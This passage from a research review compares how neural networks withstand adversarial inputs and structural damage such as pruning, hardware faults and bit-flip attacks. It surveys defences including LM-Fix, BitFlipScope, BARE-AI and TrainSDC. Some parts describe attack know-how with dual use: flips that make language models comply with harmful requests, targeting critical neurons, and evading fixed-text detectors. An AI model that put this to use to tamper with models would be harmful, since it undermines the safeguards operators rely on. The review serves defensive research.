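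As weights disappeared, the adversarially trained network began to lose accuracy earlier than the ordinary one, and the gap became noticeable after 20% faults. Dangarikar and Merkel show this comparison only as a graph and give no numbers for the ordinary network. The two networks also differed by the five extra passes, so the altered images may not be the only cause of the gap.

The figures for the adversarially trained networks show how uncertain the results are at moderate damage. The table gives averages and standard deviations over the five runs. Without faults, every version classified about 98% of normal images correctly.

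| Weights pruned beforehand | Altered images, no faults | Normal images, 40% faults | Altered images, 40% faults |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 91.2% ± 0.9 | 70.4% ± 31.1 | 60.5% ± 29.5 |
| 20% | 92.3% ± 1.5 | 80.9% ± 13.8 | 71.1% ± 10.6 |
| 40% | 91.3% ± 1.3 | 93.6% ± 1.4 | 81.1% ± 4.7 |
| 60% | 92.3% ± 1.3 | 89.1% ± 7.0 | 79.0% ± 7.4 |
| 80% | 89.6% ± 1.3 | 72.4% ± 17.0 | 54.8% ± 17.8 |

A standard deviation of 31 points means some runs had very different results. For example, four runs at 84% and one at 15% would give roughly the average and spread in the first row. With only five runs, the usual 95% confidence interval for that average extends from about 32% to the undamaged score. If the ordinary network varied anywhere near as much, a visible gap between the two average curves could easily be chance.

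The pruning results have the same problem. Dangarikar and Merkel conclude that pruning did not significantly increase sensitivity to faults, and at 80% faults every version was close to guessing. But at 40% faults, the network with 40% of its weights pruned scored 23 points higher than the unpruned one. Five runs are too few to tell whether that difference is real, and the experiment could have missed a large effect in either direction.

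The faults hit only the weights that pruning had left in place, so the network with 80% pruned and 40% faults had just 12% of its original weights, yet it still averaged 72%. The unpruned network with 80% faults had 20% of its weights and averaged 12%. This difference is too large to put down to chance. The number of surviving weights therefore matters much less than which ones they are and whether retraining has adapted the network to them.

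### Why adversarial training might make a network fragile

Dangarikar and Merkel suggest a geometric cause. A classifier divides the space of possible images into regions, one for each answer, and an attacker has to push an image across the boundary of its region. Adversarial training moves the boundary away from the training images. Losing weights then distorts the boundary and brings it closer again, so a smaller change to the image is enough to cross it.

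The earlier three-neuron network shows how this can happen. An attacker has to lower $x_2$ to 0.25 to change its answer for the input (1, 1). Deleting the link from $x_1$ to $h_1$ doesn't change the answer, but lowering $x_2$ to 0.75 is then enough to change it.

The table is consistent with this account, since at every level of pruning the faults reduced accuracy more on altered images than on normal ones. But damage could bring the boundary closer in any network, and the account requires this to happen faster after adversarial training. It also leaves a puzzle, because a boundary that starts further away should let the network take more damage before its answers change. A direct test would set the same weights to zero in an ordinary network and an adversarially trained one, then measure the smallest change to each image that alters the answer.

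Another possible cause is that adversarial training makes a network depend on fewer weights. Duddu and colleagues found that the weights of their adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network had a standard deviation of 0.125, compared with 0.032 for the regularised one. They argue that such uneven weights make some neurons much more important than others. This can be extreme in digit classifiers, where the first layer may use only three of its 32 filters, each with a single non-zero weight, after adversarial training with the same limit of 0.3 per pixel. If random faults remove 40% of the weights, all three survive 22% of the time, and all three are lost 6% of the time. The outcome would then depend heavily on chance, which might also explain why Dangarikar and Merkel's runs differed so much. Counting the weights that each network needs in order to work would show whether this is the reason.

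### Training on altered weights

There is better evidence for a link in the other direction: training a network on slightly altered weights can help it resist altered inputs.

Adversarial training suffers from robust overfitting, in which training past a certain point makes the network worse at handling altered images it hasn't seen before. *Adversarial Weight Perturbation Helps Robust Generalization* (2020) counters this by altering the weights as well. At each training step, the method finds altered images, shifts the weights in the direction that most increases the loss on those images, works out a correction for the shifted network, and then undoes the shift. This adds about 8% to the training time.

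Yu, Han and colleagues (2022) refined the method in *Robust Weight Perturbation for Adversarial Training*. Their version shifts the weights only in response to altered images that the network already handles fairly well. The table gives their results for altered CIFAR-10 images:

| Training | Accuracy at the best point | Accuracy at the end |
|---|---|---|
| adversarial inputs only | 52.3% | 45.1% |
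| plus worst-case weight shifts | 55.5% | 54.6% |
| plus the refined weight shifts | 58.6% | 58.0% |

Much of the benefit comes from preventing the late decline. Yu, Han and colleagues therefore argue that resistance to weight changes and resistance to altered inputs are "not mutually beneficial". As they made the weight shifts larger, the network became slightly better at resisting altered inputs and then clearly worse. They suggest that coping with the shifts used up capacity. On a wider network, their own refinement beat the 2020 method by 4.3 points against the attack used in the table, but by only 0.8 points against another common attack.

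Tsai and colleagues had dismissed adversarial training on weights as meaningless because the attacker and the training procedure would both adjust the same weights. The 2020 method shows that such training can work if the attacker's changes are small.

These shifts are tiny compared with structural damage. A typical limit is 0.5% of a layer's size, meaning the square root of the sum of its squared weights. Deleting a random fraction $f$ of the weights changes the layer by about $\sqrt f$ of its size. A 0.5% shift is therefore as large as deleting one weight in 40,000, while deleting 40% of the weights changes the layer by about 63%. The shifts do more harm than their size suggests because the method picks the worst direction. But a network that has learned to tolerate them may be no better at tolerating widespread deletion, and the accuracies above don't measure this.

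Sharpness-aware minimisation, a training method designed to make networks more accurate on new data, deliberately shifts the weights during training but uses ordinary images. *On the Duality Between Sharpness-Aware Minimization and Adversarial Training* (2024) reports that this alone improves resistance to adversarial inputs without reducing accuracy on normal ones.

Real hardware faults may have a similar effect. In *Faults That Fortify*, Omidi, Tahmasivand and colleagues (2026) trained three small image classifiers on a graphics card running at the lowest voltage that still let training finish, between 0.81 and 0.84 volts instead of 1.03. This causes occasional arithmetic errors, nearly all in the relatively harmless fraction bits. These networks resisted altered images better than networks trained at normal voltage, both with and without adversarial training. The gain was smaller for MobileNetV3,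 the deepest of the three. The card also used 34% to 39% less power.

This result is surprising because *Adversarial Weight Perturbation Helps Robust Generalization* found that random weight shifts of up to 30% of a layer's size barely improved resistance to altered inputs, and the errors at low voltage are also random and far smaller. Those errors do affect every calculation in training, which may matter. Omidi and colleagues used only one kind of attack, so the result needs checking with others. They also ran the finished networks at normal voltage and excluded attacks on the weights, so their experiment doesn't show whether a network trained on faulty hardware tolerates faults later.

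### Which links adversarial inputs use

Another way to look for a connection between adversarial inputs and structural damage is to trace which links the inputs pass through. In *An Adversarial Robustness Perspective on the Topology of Neural Networks*, Goibert, Ricatte and Dohmatob (2022) propose that these inputs exploit neglected links, whose weights grew little or shrank during training. For each image, they multiply the weight of every neglected link by the value it carries, then describe how the links join into larger clusters as weaker ones are added. A detector trained on these patterns from normal images alone could often recognise altered ones. On photographs of house numbers, it scored 0.87 (0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect), against 0.78 and 0.71 for two established methods. It also worked better with neglected links than with well-trained ones. On a harder task with 100 classes,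 it could barely detect two of the three attacks.

If this is right, the two kinds of attacker exploit different parts of a network. A structural attacker would target the neurons whose incoming weights changed most in training, which in Meyes and colleagues' tests tended to be the most important ones. Adversarial inputs would have much of their effect through links that the network hardly needs.

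Deleting neglected links might then even make a network safer. Goibert and colleagues found some sign of this in a small digit classifier, which seemed to resist altered images best with about 67% of its links pruned. They also give a theoretical argument for ReLU networks. The sensitivity of output $y_k$ to input $x_j$ is a sum over all the active paths between them:

$$\frac{\partial y_k}{\partial x_j}=\sum_{\alpha}W(\alpha)$$

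where $W(\alpha)$ is the product of the weights along path $\alpha$. Pruning leaves fewer paths and so fewer terms in the sum. But the terms can be positive or negative, and removing one may leave another with nothing to cancel it. In the network of three neurons, the two paths from $x_1$ to the output cancel, and deleting one of them gives the attacker a second input to exploit. In Dangarikar and Merkel's experiment, pruning had little effect on resistance to altered images, though they removed the smallest weights instead of those that had grown least.

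The shape of a network may matter too, but the evidence is weak. In *Correlation Analysis Between the Robustness of Sparse Neural Networks...*, Ben Amor, Stier and Granitzer (2021) built digit classifiers from 100 random small-world graphs and trained each six times. Most correlations between a graph's properties and its network's resistance to altered inputs were weak or moderate. Some are also hard to interpret. For a single-pixel attack, for example, the paper gives the correlation between the number of weights and the error rate as −0.58 in a table but 0.55 in the text. Ben Amor and colleagues decline to draw strong conclusions.

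*Exploring robust architectures for deep artificial neural networks* (2022) reports that some properties of a network's graph predict resistance to noise and adversarial inputs before training begins, most reliably for large networks and complex tasks. One of these properties is curvature, which measures how closely the neighbourhoods of linked nodes overlap. In Boccato and colleagues' removal experiment, by contrast, the three irregular designs did about equally well. Nobody seems to have run both tests on the same set of differently shaped networks, which would show whether the shapes that resist altered inputs also tolerate missing neurons.

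### How far the two problems are distinct

Adversarial inputs and structural damage are separate problems by definition, but it is much less certain that defending against one makes a network more vulnerable to the other. Only Dangarikar and Merkel have directly compared ordinary and adversarially trained networks as they lost weights, and they used one small design and one easy dataset. The experiments with altered weights are also evidence against a simple trade-off, because small weight changes during training improved resistance to altered inputs.

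For large language models, no published experiment seems to have measured tolerance of missing weights or neurons before and after adversarial training. The results from digit classifiers may not apply, because the worst damage to a language model often comes from losing a handful of critical parts. Further training has tended to leave those parts in the same places. Adversarial training that starts from a finished model will therefore probably leave its single points of failure in place, even if it makes the model more resistant to harmful prompts. Researchers could check this with little compute by running the same search for critical neurons before and after the training. Until someone does, a good score on adversarial inputs is not evidence that a language model can survive damage.

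## Tests of protective measures

Adversarial training offers no reliable protection against structural damage, so researchers have developed measures aimed specifically at such damage. Some make a network depend less on any one part, either through training or by adding spare parts. Others limit how large a wrong value can become, or find and repair the damage. Many work well against random faults, but researchers have tested few against an attacker who knows about the defence.

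### Training with simulated faults

Dropout, which may explain why AlexNet's dense layers were so sturdy, is the simplest way to train for missing parts. In El-Mhamdi and colleagues' digit classifiers, it worked best when it silenced neurons at about the rate at which they later crashed. Their own penalty, derived from the variance formula, has a similar effect. It adds this term to the training loss $L$:

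$$\lambda\sum_i\Big(\frac{\partial L}{\partial y_i}\,y_i\Big)^2$$

The term in brackets estimates how much the loss would change if neuron $i$ output zero, and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty. Because of the square, one neuron with an effect of 1 adds ten times as much to the penalty as ten neurons with an effect of 0.1 each. The penalty made networks about as resilient as dropout did.

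Neither method prepares a network well for a carefully chosen combination of failures. For example, if dropout disabled each neuron 10% of the time, it would disable the four critical neurons of Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct together at only one training step in 10,000.

Bit flips require a different kind of training, because they can enlarge a weight as well as remove it. In *Random and Adversarial Bit Error Robustness*, Stutz, Chandramoorthy and colleagues (2021) flipped random bits of the stored weights at each training step and trained the intact and damaged versions together. They also clipped the weights, for example to between −0.05 and 0.05. Clipping helps because training rewards confident answers, and a network with small weights can be confident only by combining many of them, so it depends less on any one. When they rewarded less confident answers instead, the error rate of a clipped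 network with 1% of its bits flipped rose from 13% to 29%. Shrinking every weight by the same factor would not help, because the errors would shrink by that factor too.

With 1% of bits flipped at random, their best 8-bit network misclassified 6.4% of CIFAR-10 images, compared with 32% for a network without clipping or bit-error training. They then let an attacker who knew all the weights choose the flips. The table gives the worst error rate over 80 attempts, where guessing would give about 90%:

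| Training | No flips | 160 flips | 320 flips | 640 flips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| no clipping or bit errors | 4.9% | 91.2% | 91.2% | 91.2% |
| clipping | 5.3% | 20.5% | 60.8% | 83.9% |
| clipping and random flips | 5.4% | 14.7% | 33.9% | 80.4% |
| clipping and flips chosen by an attack | 5.5% | 15.2% | 26.2% | 77.4% |

Training on random flips gave surprisingly good protection against chosen ones, perhaps partly because each training step used about 880,000 flips, more than 1,000 times as many as the attacker could make. The protection still failed at 640 flips. On Tiny ImageNet, a harder set of images, it failed sooner. The network trained on chosen flips misclassified 38% of images before any flips, 53% after 80 flips and 98% after 240.

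The training faults also have to vary. Stutz and colleagues trained a network on one fixed pattern of flips. It misclassified 7.4% of images when the flips followed that pattern and 61.6% when they followed random patterns of the same size. A manufacturer therefore couldn't measure the faults of one chip and use them to train a network for all its chips.

McCourt, Fiete and Chuang (2026), in *Fault-tolerant foundation models*, applied fault training to language models. They trained thousands of models with up to about a billion weights. During training and use, they set random blocks of four weights to zero, choosing new blocks for each calculation. They then worked out how large an undamaged model would have to be to predict text equally well. If a model with a billion weights only matched an undamaged one with 600 million, its useful share would be 60%.

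As the models grew, this share first fell and then, beyond a certain size, began to rise. The rise is encouraging because simple repetition would make the share keep falling. McCourt and colleagues conjecture that it never falls to zero if faults are rare enough, but a model with a billion weights is too small to settle this. The models also needed more training text as the fault rate rose. All the faults were random, and none affected normalisation, activation functions or the input and output layers.

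### Spreading the load in a finished model

Training a large model again is expensive. *Rotated Robustness* instead changes how a finished model stores its weights. In OPT-125M, some of the most harmful single-bit flips hit weights that receive the same unusually large input, about 6, while neighbouring inputs mostly stay between −0.2 and 0.2. The same error in a weight therefore does at least 30 times as much harm there. The method mixes the inputs $X$ with a rotation $Q$ and applies the reverse rotation to the weights $W$:

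$$XW=(XQ)(Q^{\top}W)$$

The result is the same apart from rounding, but the large value is now spread over many inputs. For example, a rotation can turn the pair (6, 0) into (4.24, 4.24). Spreading one large value evenly over 4,096 inputs would divide its size by 64.

None of the protected models collapsed in experiments with 1,000 trials of random flips. An attacker who knew the rotation had to make thousands of flips to recreate specific failures that had originally taken one. On an Nvidia H200, the rotation slowed prompt reading by 5% to 14% and answer writing by 0.5% to 10%.

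These tests covered only the 8-bit weights in the model's large matrices, not the normalisation weights or the scale factors that convert stored integers into real values. CoarseHammer, the attack that requires no knowledge of the weights, targets high-precision values like these. The rotation also mixes a matrix's inputs but not its outputs, so silencing one of the critical down-projection neurons would do as much damage as it would without the rotation.

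### Spare neurons and voting copies

Duplicating every neuron and halving the outgoing weights doubles the number of crashes that the one-layer theorem allows. Sometimes it is enough to duplicate only the neurons with the largest outgoing weights, which adds far fewer neurons. Suppose the spare accuracy is 0.08 and one neuron has an outgoing weight of 0.1, while all the other weights are much smaller. The bound is 0.08/0.1 = 0.8, so it doesn't guarantee that the network can lose even one neuron. Replacing that neuron with two copies, each with a weight of 0.05, raises the bound to 1.6, which covers one crash. Four copies, each with a weight of 0.025, raise it to 3.2, which covers three.

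Spare neurons don't help if one of them sends an enormous wrong value. Running several copies of the whole network and taking the median of their answers can handle this. If three copies give 0.7, 0.7 and 1,000, the average is about 334 but the median is still 0.7. If each copy fails independently 1% of the time, at least two of the three fail together only about 0.03% of the time.

Three copies need about three times the computing power, which *LM-Fix* (Tahmasivand, Zahran and colleagues, 2025) describes as impractical for large deployments. The copies must also fail independently, as El-Mhamdi and colleagues assume for their 20 copies. If copies share a graphics card, one attack could damage them all.

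### Capping wrong values

El Mhamdi and Guerraoui showed that no network tolerates a Byzantine neuron with unlimited output, which suggests capping every neuron's output as a simple defence. Suppose a neuron normally sends at most 4 through a link with a weight of 0.01. If a flipped bit raises its output to 30,000, the next neuron's sum rises by about 300. With a cap of 4, the sum can be wrong by at most 0.04.

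A cap doesn't correct values that are too small, so it can't protect against the loss of a super weight. It also doesn't catch harmful flips that keep values within the normal range. The network's final scores need their own cap, because a flip in the last layer affects them directly. In Stutz and colleagues' unprotected network, attacking the last layer alone did as much damage as attacking all layers.

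Activations are harder to cap in language models because these models normally produce massive activations. A low cap would remove a signal that the model may need, but a high cap would let corrupted values elsewhere in the model grow to thousands. Separate caps for different entries of the running state could be tighter. Models with gated attention might also tolerate lower caps because their extreme values are smaller.

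There is little direct evidence on how well caps work. In *BARE-AI*, Rahaman, Bhattacharya and colleagues (2026) compare two range-limiting methods with their own system, BARE-AI. After 1,000 flips, the two methods had recovery scores of 75% and 76%, compared with 88% and 89% for BARE-AI on two image classifiers. They don't name the network used for the range-limiting methods in this comparison, so the gap is hard to interpret.

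McCourt and colleagues base their simulated faults on a chip design that removes wrong values instead of capping them. The chip keeps each number's remainders after division by a few small numbers and uses them to check its arithmetic. For example, 14 and 9 both leave a remainder of 4 when divided by 5, so their product, 126, must leave the same remainder as 4 × 4, which is 1. If a bit flip turns 126 into 254, the remainder becomes 4, and the chip detects the error and discards the block of four products that contains it. This turns a Byzantine failure into a crash, which the model has been trained for.

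### Error-correcting memory and parity checks

Common error-correcting memory adds eight check bits to each group of 64 data bits, so it needs 12.5% more space. It can repair one flipped bit per group, which protects very well against rare, independent faults. If each bit has a one in a million chance of being wrong, only about two groups in a billion contain two or more errors. At an error rate of 1%, which chips running at very low voltage can reach, that share rises to 13.5%, according to Stutz and colleagues.

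An attacker can also force several bit flips into one group, as GPUThor did. Stronger codes can repair more flips, but Rahaman and colleagues point out that the overhead grows with the number of flips a code must correct. Error-correcting memory does not help when a faulty processor miscalculates using correct weights.

A parity check detects some errors without using extra memory. *BitFlipScope* (Karamat, Saif and Chamon, 2025) describes a version for image transformers that replaces the least important bit of each weight with one that makes the number of ones even. If the number is later odd, the system sets the weight to zero. This kept accuracy above 85% with two in every 100,000 bits flipped. However, the check would miss two flips in the same weight, and setting a damaged super weight to zero could by itself ruin a language model.

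### Systems that find and repair damage

LM-Fix runs a fixed test text through the language model after each answer and compares the model's internal result with a stored reference. If the two differ, it looks for the damaged weights and recalculates them from backup data before the user sees an answer. The backup data takes 1.9% to 5% as much memory as the model and can restore up to 50 weights per layer. Repair was more than 100 times faster than reloading the model.

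Tahmasivand and colleagues tested LM-Fix by making 500,000 random single-bit flips in each of ten models. Using a 200-token test text, LM-Fix detected between 91.1% and 99.8% of the flips and slowed the models by 1% to 7.7%. Most of the missed flips were in the least important bits and had no meaningful effect on perplexity. LM-Fix also detected every case of two attacks designed to make a model comply with harmful requests.

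Neither attack tried to evade LM-Fix. Karamat and colleagues warn that a fixed text may not activate every neuron, so an attacker could look for damage that the text doesn't reveal. The problem could be worse in a mixture-of-experts model, where 200 tokens might never reach some experts. All ten models tested were dense, meaning every token uses all the weights.

BitFlipScope finds the damaged layer, even without a clean copy of the model. It makes each layer's contribution slightly weaker or stronger and measures how much the loss changes. In tests with one harmful flip at a time, the damaged layer stood out because the loss fell when its contribution was weaker and rose sharply when it was stronger. Switching the layer off restored much of the accuracy on MMLU, the four-choice exam:

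| Model | Intact | After one flip | Damaged layer switched off |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 61% | 3.2% | 51% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 69% | 3.9% | 56% |

These scores probably overstate how well the repair works, since removing a layer often harms written mathematics much more than multiple-choice answers. Switching off the layer that creates the massive activations might also do more harm than the bit flip. If a clean copy is available, BitFlipScope can replace the damaged weights, and doing so restored full accuracy in every test.

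BARE-AI uses counters in the chip to record statistics about each layer's activations, such as the share that are close to zero. A small classifier uses these statistics to detect damage to the network. If it detects any, the system resets unusually large weights in the suspect layers to their layer's average. The repair worked well for image classifiers. ResNet-50's accuracy fell from 75.3% to 5.2% after 20 bit flips and recovered to 72.5%. For Llama-3.2-1B, 100 bit flips reduced accuracy from 67.3% to 22%, and the repair raised it only to 27%.

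Rahaman and colleagues attribute the poor result to errors building up over many layers and to the loss of the weights' exact values. Another possible cause is that the repair also resets healthy weights that are naturally very large, which some language models need to work. The system uses less than 3% more energy but adds about 10% to response time. In some tests, it also raised false alarms in up to about 4% of checks on healthy networks.

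Training needs separate protection because an error in one step can affect all later ones. Xia, Xu and colleagues (2026) found in *TrainSDC* that errors in attention's queries and keys barely affected the loss at first but caused the most lasting harm. Their system therefore calculates queries and keys twice and compares the results. It checks for other errors by comparing changes in the size of the running state across graphics cards, and repeats a training step if anything looks wrong.

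It also multiplies the loss by $2^{15}$ before calculating the corrections to the weights, then divides the corrections by the same factor. Very small numbers have many exponent bits set to 0, and flipping one to 1 makes the number much larger. Scaling up sets more of these bits to 1, so a flip is more likely to shrink the number, which does less harm.

In a severe test that corrupted 100,000 values at a time, unprotected training failed completely. With protection, the two models finished with a perplexity only about 0.17 higher than without faults. Protection added 1.65% to the running time for one model and 6.76% for the other. The comparison between cards caught only 17 of 48 small errors in the first model and 7 of 48 in the second.

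TrainSDC covers temporary calculation errors but not damage to stored weights. A permanent defect might produce the same wrong result twice and so pass the check on queries and keys. Tyagi and colleagues found that such defects can change what a model learns while its training loss still looks normal, so monitoring the loss can also miss them.

### Tests with an informed attacker

A defence may stop existing attacks and still fail against one designed to get around it. Stutz and colleagues describe an earlier defence that stored each weight as a single bit. The attack in use at the time needed 541 bit flips to break the network, but an attack that pushed all images towards one chosen answer needed only 35.

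| Measure | Random faults | Deliberately chosen damage | Attacker adapted to the defence |
|---|---|---|---|
| clipping and bit-error training | yes | yes | yes |
| training with dropped weights | yes | no | no |
| rotation | yes | yes | yes, but only 8-bit weights |
| copies with a median vote | yes | no | no |
| LM-Fix | yes | yes | no |
| BitFlipScope | no | yes | no |
| BARE-AI | yes | yes | yes, but only image classifiers |
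| TrainSDC | yes | no | no |

Stutz and colleagues' test is the most straightforward, because their defence consists entirely of the weights and the number format, and the attacker knew both. BARE-AI detected at least 93.8% of attacks in which the flips and inputs were chosen to keep the activation statistics looking normal. But if it misses 5.8% of attacks, an attacker who can keep trying has about an even chance of getting through within 12 independent attempts. The operator would therefore have to stop the attacker at the first alarm, as well as repair the model.

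### Protecting only the critical weights

Guarding a short list of weights requires very little memory or computing time. A model with seven billion 16-bit weights takes up 14 gigabytes, while the values and positions of 1,000 critical weights fit in about 7 kilobytes, and three backup copies in 21 kilobytes. A program could check and restore these weights many times a second. Rahaman and colleagues use the same reasoning to protect BARE-AI's own data, which takes up only a few kilobytes.

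The weakness of protecting a list of targets is that an attacker needs only one harmful target that isn't on it. Guo and colleagues found 53 harmful bits in one model. Protecting 50 of them would make a random flip 94% less likely to hit one, but it would hardly hinder an attacker who could reach the other three. Galil and colleagues' test of MobileNet-V2 showed that even a long list can fail.

Which weights need protection also depends on the kind of damage. A model may have only a few weights that it can't work without, but flipping the top exponent bit can make almost any 16-bit weight enormous. A short list of protected weights can't cover that, so it needs to be combined with a limit on the size of weights or activations. *Rotated Robustness* also cites an attack on scale factors that defeats existing methods of protecting critical bits.

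The defender has an advantage when a collapse requires several parts to fail together. For example, protecting any one of Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct's four critical neurons should prevent the collapse that occurs when all four are silenced. To protect the model fully, the defender would also have to find every other harmful set, and no existing search is guaranteed to find them all.

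## How much each problem has been studied, and why

Researchers publish far more papers on adversarial inputs than on hardware faults in neural networks. They have still studied structural damage, but much of that research goes by other names, such as pruning and ablation, and belongs to fields whose researchers often overlook one another's work.

### Counting the papers

The security researcher Nicholas Carlini kept a well-known list of papers on adversarial inputs. In a reading guide last updated in November 2019, Carlini (2018) called the list unfiltered and said it had more than 1,000 papers. It had 13,697 entries when it stopped growing in September 2025, according to Waseda University's *New pages*.

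A research group at Waseda University in Japan has continued the list automatically, using a program trained on Carlini's entries to recognise similar papers by their wording. The continuation includes every new arXiv preprint that the program scores at 40% or more. By 1 September 2026 it held 2,806 papers, about eight for each day covered.

In tests, the program scored a genuine entry higher than an unrelated paper 99.8% of the time. But the low threshold also lets in papers on neighbouring topics. The entries for August 2026 include work on poisoned training data, web firewalls and prompt injection, which hides instructions in text that a model reads. They also include Dangarikar and Merkel's experiment with missing weights, which scored 99% even though it is research on structural damage. The list therefore overstates the amount of research on adversarial inputs.

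Two systematic reviews count the studies of hardware faults. *A Systematic Literature Review on Hardware Reliability Assessment Methods* (Ahmadilivani, Taheri and colleagues, 2023) surveyed ways of testing how well neural networks cope with faulty hardware. *Assessment and Enhancement of Hardware Reliability for Deep Neural Networks* (Ahmadilivani) gives the number of papers covered as 139, from 2017 to 2022.

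For *Resilience of deep learning applications*, Bolchini, Cassano and Miele (2024) searched two databases of published research for terms such as "fault tolerance" and "soft error" (a temporary bit flip) together with terms for neural networks. The search returned 2,163 results from January 2019 to March 2024, many of them about using neural networks to diagnose faults in other equipment, such as power lines. Bolchini and colleagues discarded the irrelevant results, added papers they found through references, and read 244. They judged 222 eligible and reported on 85.

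| What was counted | Period | Papers | Papers per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| additions to Carlini's list | Nov 2019 – Sept 2025 | up to 12,700 | up to 2,200 |
| Waseda University's continuation | Sept 2025 – Sept 2026 | 2,806 | 2,900 |
| Ahmadilivani and colleagues' review | 2017 – 2022 | 139 | 23 |
| papers Bolchini and colleagues read | Jan 2019 – Mar 2024 | 244 | 46 |
| their raw search results | Jan 2019 – Mar 2024 | 2,163 | 410 |

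Research on hardware faults is clearly a smaller field than research on adversarial inputs. Carlini's list of adversarial-input papers has nearly 50 times as many papers as Bolchini and colleagues read on hardware faults, and about 5 times as many as their raw search returned. Neither ratio is reliable. Carlini's list is unfiltered, whereas Bolchini and colleagues left out very short papers, narrow case studies and work tied to particular designs such as vision transformers. Their raw search total is inflated, because they discarded most of those results as irrelevant, but even that total is much smaller than Carlini's.

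The field is still substantial. Bolchini and colleagues found that 86 people, in 14 research groups, had each written at least three of the 222 eligible papers. The number of papers is also a poor measure of progress. Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018) argued in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* that papers on defences against adversarial inputs had mostly studied abstract games unrelated to any specific security concern.

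### Researchers who saw a gap

Several researchers have said damage to the network itself gets too little attention. In 2017, Cheney and colleagues wrote that people considered image classifiers robust because of tests that altered the images, not the network. In 2019, Rakin and colleagues called adversarial inputs the most widely investigated threat and said researchers had not yet thoroughly explored the security of the weights. In 2021, Tsai and colleagues warned that testing only against altered inputs could give a false sense of robustness.

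The claims from 2026 are narrower. Sulyok and colleagues say only that researchers understand less about how sparsity affects robustness than about its other benefits. Dangarikar and Merkel nearly contradict the earlier claims, writing that pruning, adversarial inputs and weight faults have each been studied extensively, and that only their combination has received little study.

These statements are weak evidence, because authors have an incentive to present their topic as neglected and may not know the work in other fields. Cheney and colleagues cite four earlier works on robustness to internal changes. Judging by their titles, one is about deleting redundant inputs and another is about a training technique. They cite none of the fault-tolerance experiments from around 1990, such as Carter and colleagues' work on CMAC, so the subject looked newer than it was.

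### One operation under many names

Setting a weight to zero is the same operation whether an engineer, an attacker or a neuroscientist does it. But each field has its own vocabulary and a different reason for doing it:

| Field | Common terms | What researchers want to find out |
|---|---|---|
| hardware engineering | fault injection, soft error, stuck-at fault | whether a product keeps working on a faulty chip |
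| security | bit-flip attack, fault attack | how little an attacker has to change |
| learning theory | weight perturbation | how far the output can move |
| compression | pruning | which parts a network can do without |
| interpretability, the study of how networks work inside | ablation, knockout, lesioning | what a particular part does |
| network science | percolation, dismantling | when a network breaks into pieces |

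Some papers on compression contain the experiment that a study of structural damage would need. *Spectral structural distortion reveals redundant neurons in neural networks* (2026) proposes a score for deciding which neurons to prune, starting with the lowest-scoring. To check the score, the experimenters removed groups of neurons from LeNet-5, a small digit classifier, and measured the immediate loss of accuracy without retraining. Removing high-scoring neurons reduced accuracy more than removing low-scoring ones. An attacker could use the same ranking to target the highest-scoring neurons.

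The counts above leave out most of this work, so they support the claim that *hardware faults* get less study than adversarial inputs, but not the broader claim that structural damage in general does. Testing the broader claim would require picking out the pruning and interpretability papers that measure damage before any retraining.

### What three reference lists have in common

Reference lists roughly show how much researchers in these fields read each other's work. The 108 references in Bolchini and colleagues' review are nearly all about hardware faults, fault-simulation tools and ways to protect networks. Judging by the titles, none is about adversarial inputs or bit-flip attacks, although Rakin and colleagues' attack and DeepHammer were both published in the period the review covers.

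Sulyok and colleagues cite 34 works, mainly on pruning, sparse training and network science. None of the titles mentions hardware faults, bit flips or adversarial inputs. Their abstract lists an "adversarial attack" among the disturbances they tested, but this apparently means removing the strongest links first. They never altered an input, so a reader searching for research on adversarial inputs could find this paper by mistake.

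Dangarikar and Merkel's 20 references are the exception, as they cover pruning, adversarial inputs, accidental faults and bit-flip attacks. A table in the paper sorts 15 earlier works by topic. Eight cover only one topic (pruning, adversarial inputs or weight faults), five combine pruning with adversarial inputs, and two combine adversarial inputs with weight faults. None combines pruning with faults, but the text mentions a 1991 study that does, in which Segee and Carter found that pruning made little difference to how well a network tolerated the loss of a single weight.

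Three reference lists are far too few to measure how often the fields cite one another, and papers can have relevant content that their titles don't mention. Other papers also show some contact between the fields. *Balancing Robustness and Efficiency in Embedded DNNs Through Activation Function Selection* (2025), a paper on small devices, cites the 2019 security paper *Terminal brain damage* alongside reliability research. Galil and colleagues used an approximation from pruning to help choose which signs to flip.

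### Why adversarial inputs got more attention

One likely reason structural attacks have been studied less is that they require deeper access to the model, which makes the threat seem more remote. Adversarial inputs can work even if the attacker has no access to the model, as *Adversarial Attacks and Defences Competition* (2018) points out. But this only partly explains the difference, since any researcher can delete weights from a model on their own computer. And if Gilmer and colleagues are right, practical danger wasn't the main guide for research on adversarial inputs. Access has also become less of an obstacle since 2025, with Rowhammer attacks on graphics cards and CoarseHammer, though these still require running a program on the victim's machine.

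A more convincing reason is that adversarial inputs were easy to define and compare. An adversarial input has to be close to the original, and all the defences tested in *On adaptive attacks to adversarial example defenses* measure closeness with the same family of distances, the $\ell_p$ norms. Suppose an attacker changes 100 pixels by 0.1 each:

- The $\ell_\infty$ distance is the largest single change, 0.1.
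- The $\ell_2$ distance is the square root of the sum of the squared changes, $\sqrt{100\times0.1^2}=1$.
- The $\ell_0$ distance is the number of changed pixels, 100.

Two groups that choose the same norm and limit can compare their results directly. A 2017 competition at NIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, also tested attacks and defences against each other.

Fault research had no such shared standards. Bolchini and colleagues found that some papers report the average time to failure, others the rate of silent errors, and others whether the output is still usable. Researchers often compare a new protection only with an unprotected network. Software was made available for only 14 of the 76 papers with new technical work. The number of deleted links would be as simple a measure as the number of changed pixels, but researchers had not agreed on a measure. The lack of shared standards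 may also be partly a result of the field's smaller size, because a larger field has more people to build and maintain shared tests.

For language models, research on inputs has lost part of this advantage. *Position* (2025) argues that attacks on these models pose problems that are less clearly defined, harder to solve and harder to evaluate than the older problems with images. An attacker might use any text, so the threat can no longer be defined as a small change to an original input.

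Researchers who study adversarial inputs also usually assumed that the hardware was reliable. Fault researchers assume instead that the inputs are genuine. Bolchini and colleagues, for example, state this assumption and exclude adversarial attacks as external faults. Each field could therefore treat the other's problem as out of scope. Reliable hardware is harder to assume now that companies train models on thousands of chips and report silent errors within weeks.

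The belief in graceful degradation also made structural damage seem less urgent. In 2024, Bolchini and colleagues repeated an earlier finding that setting a single weight to zero generally doesn't affect a network's result. This still holds for nearly every weight, but Llama-7B's super weight, reported the same year, was an exception. Searches since 2025 have found critical parts in many more language models.

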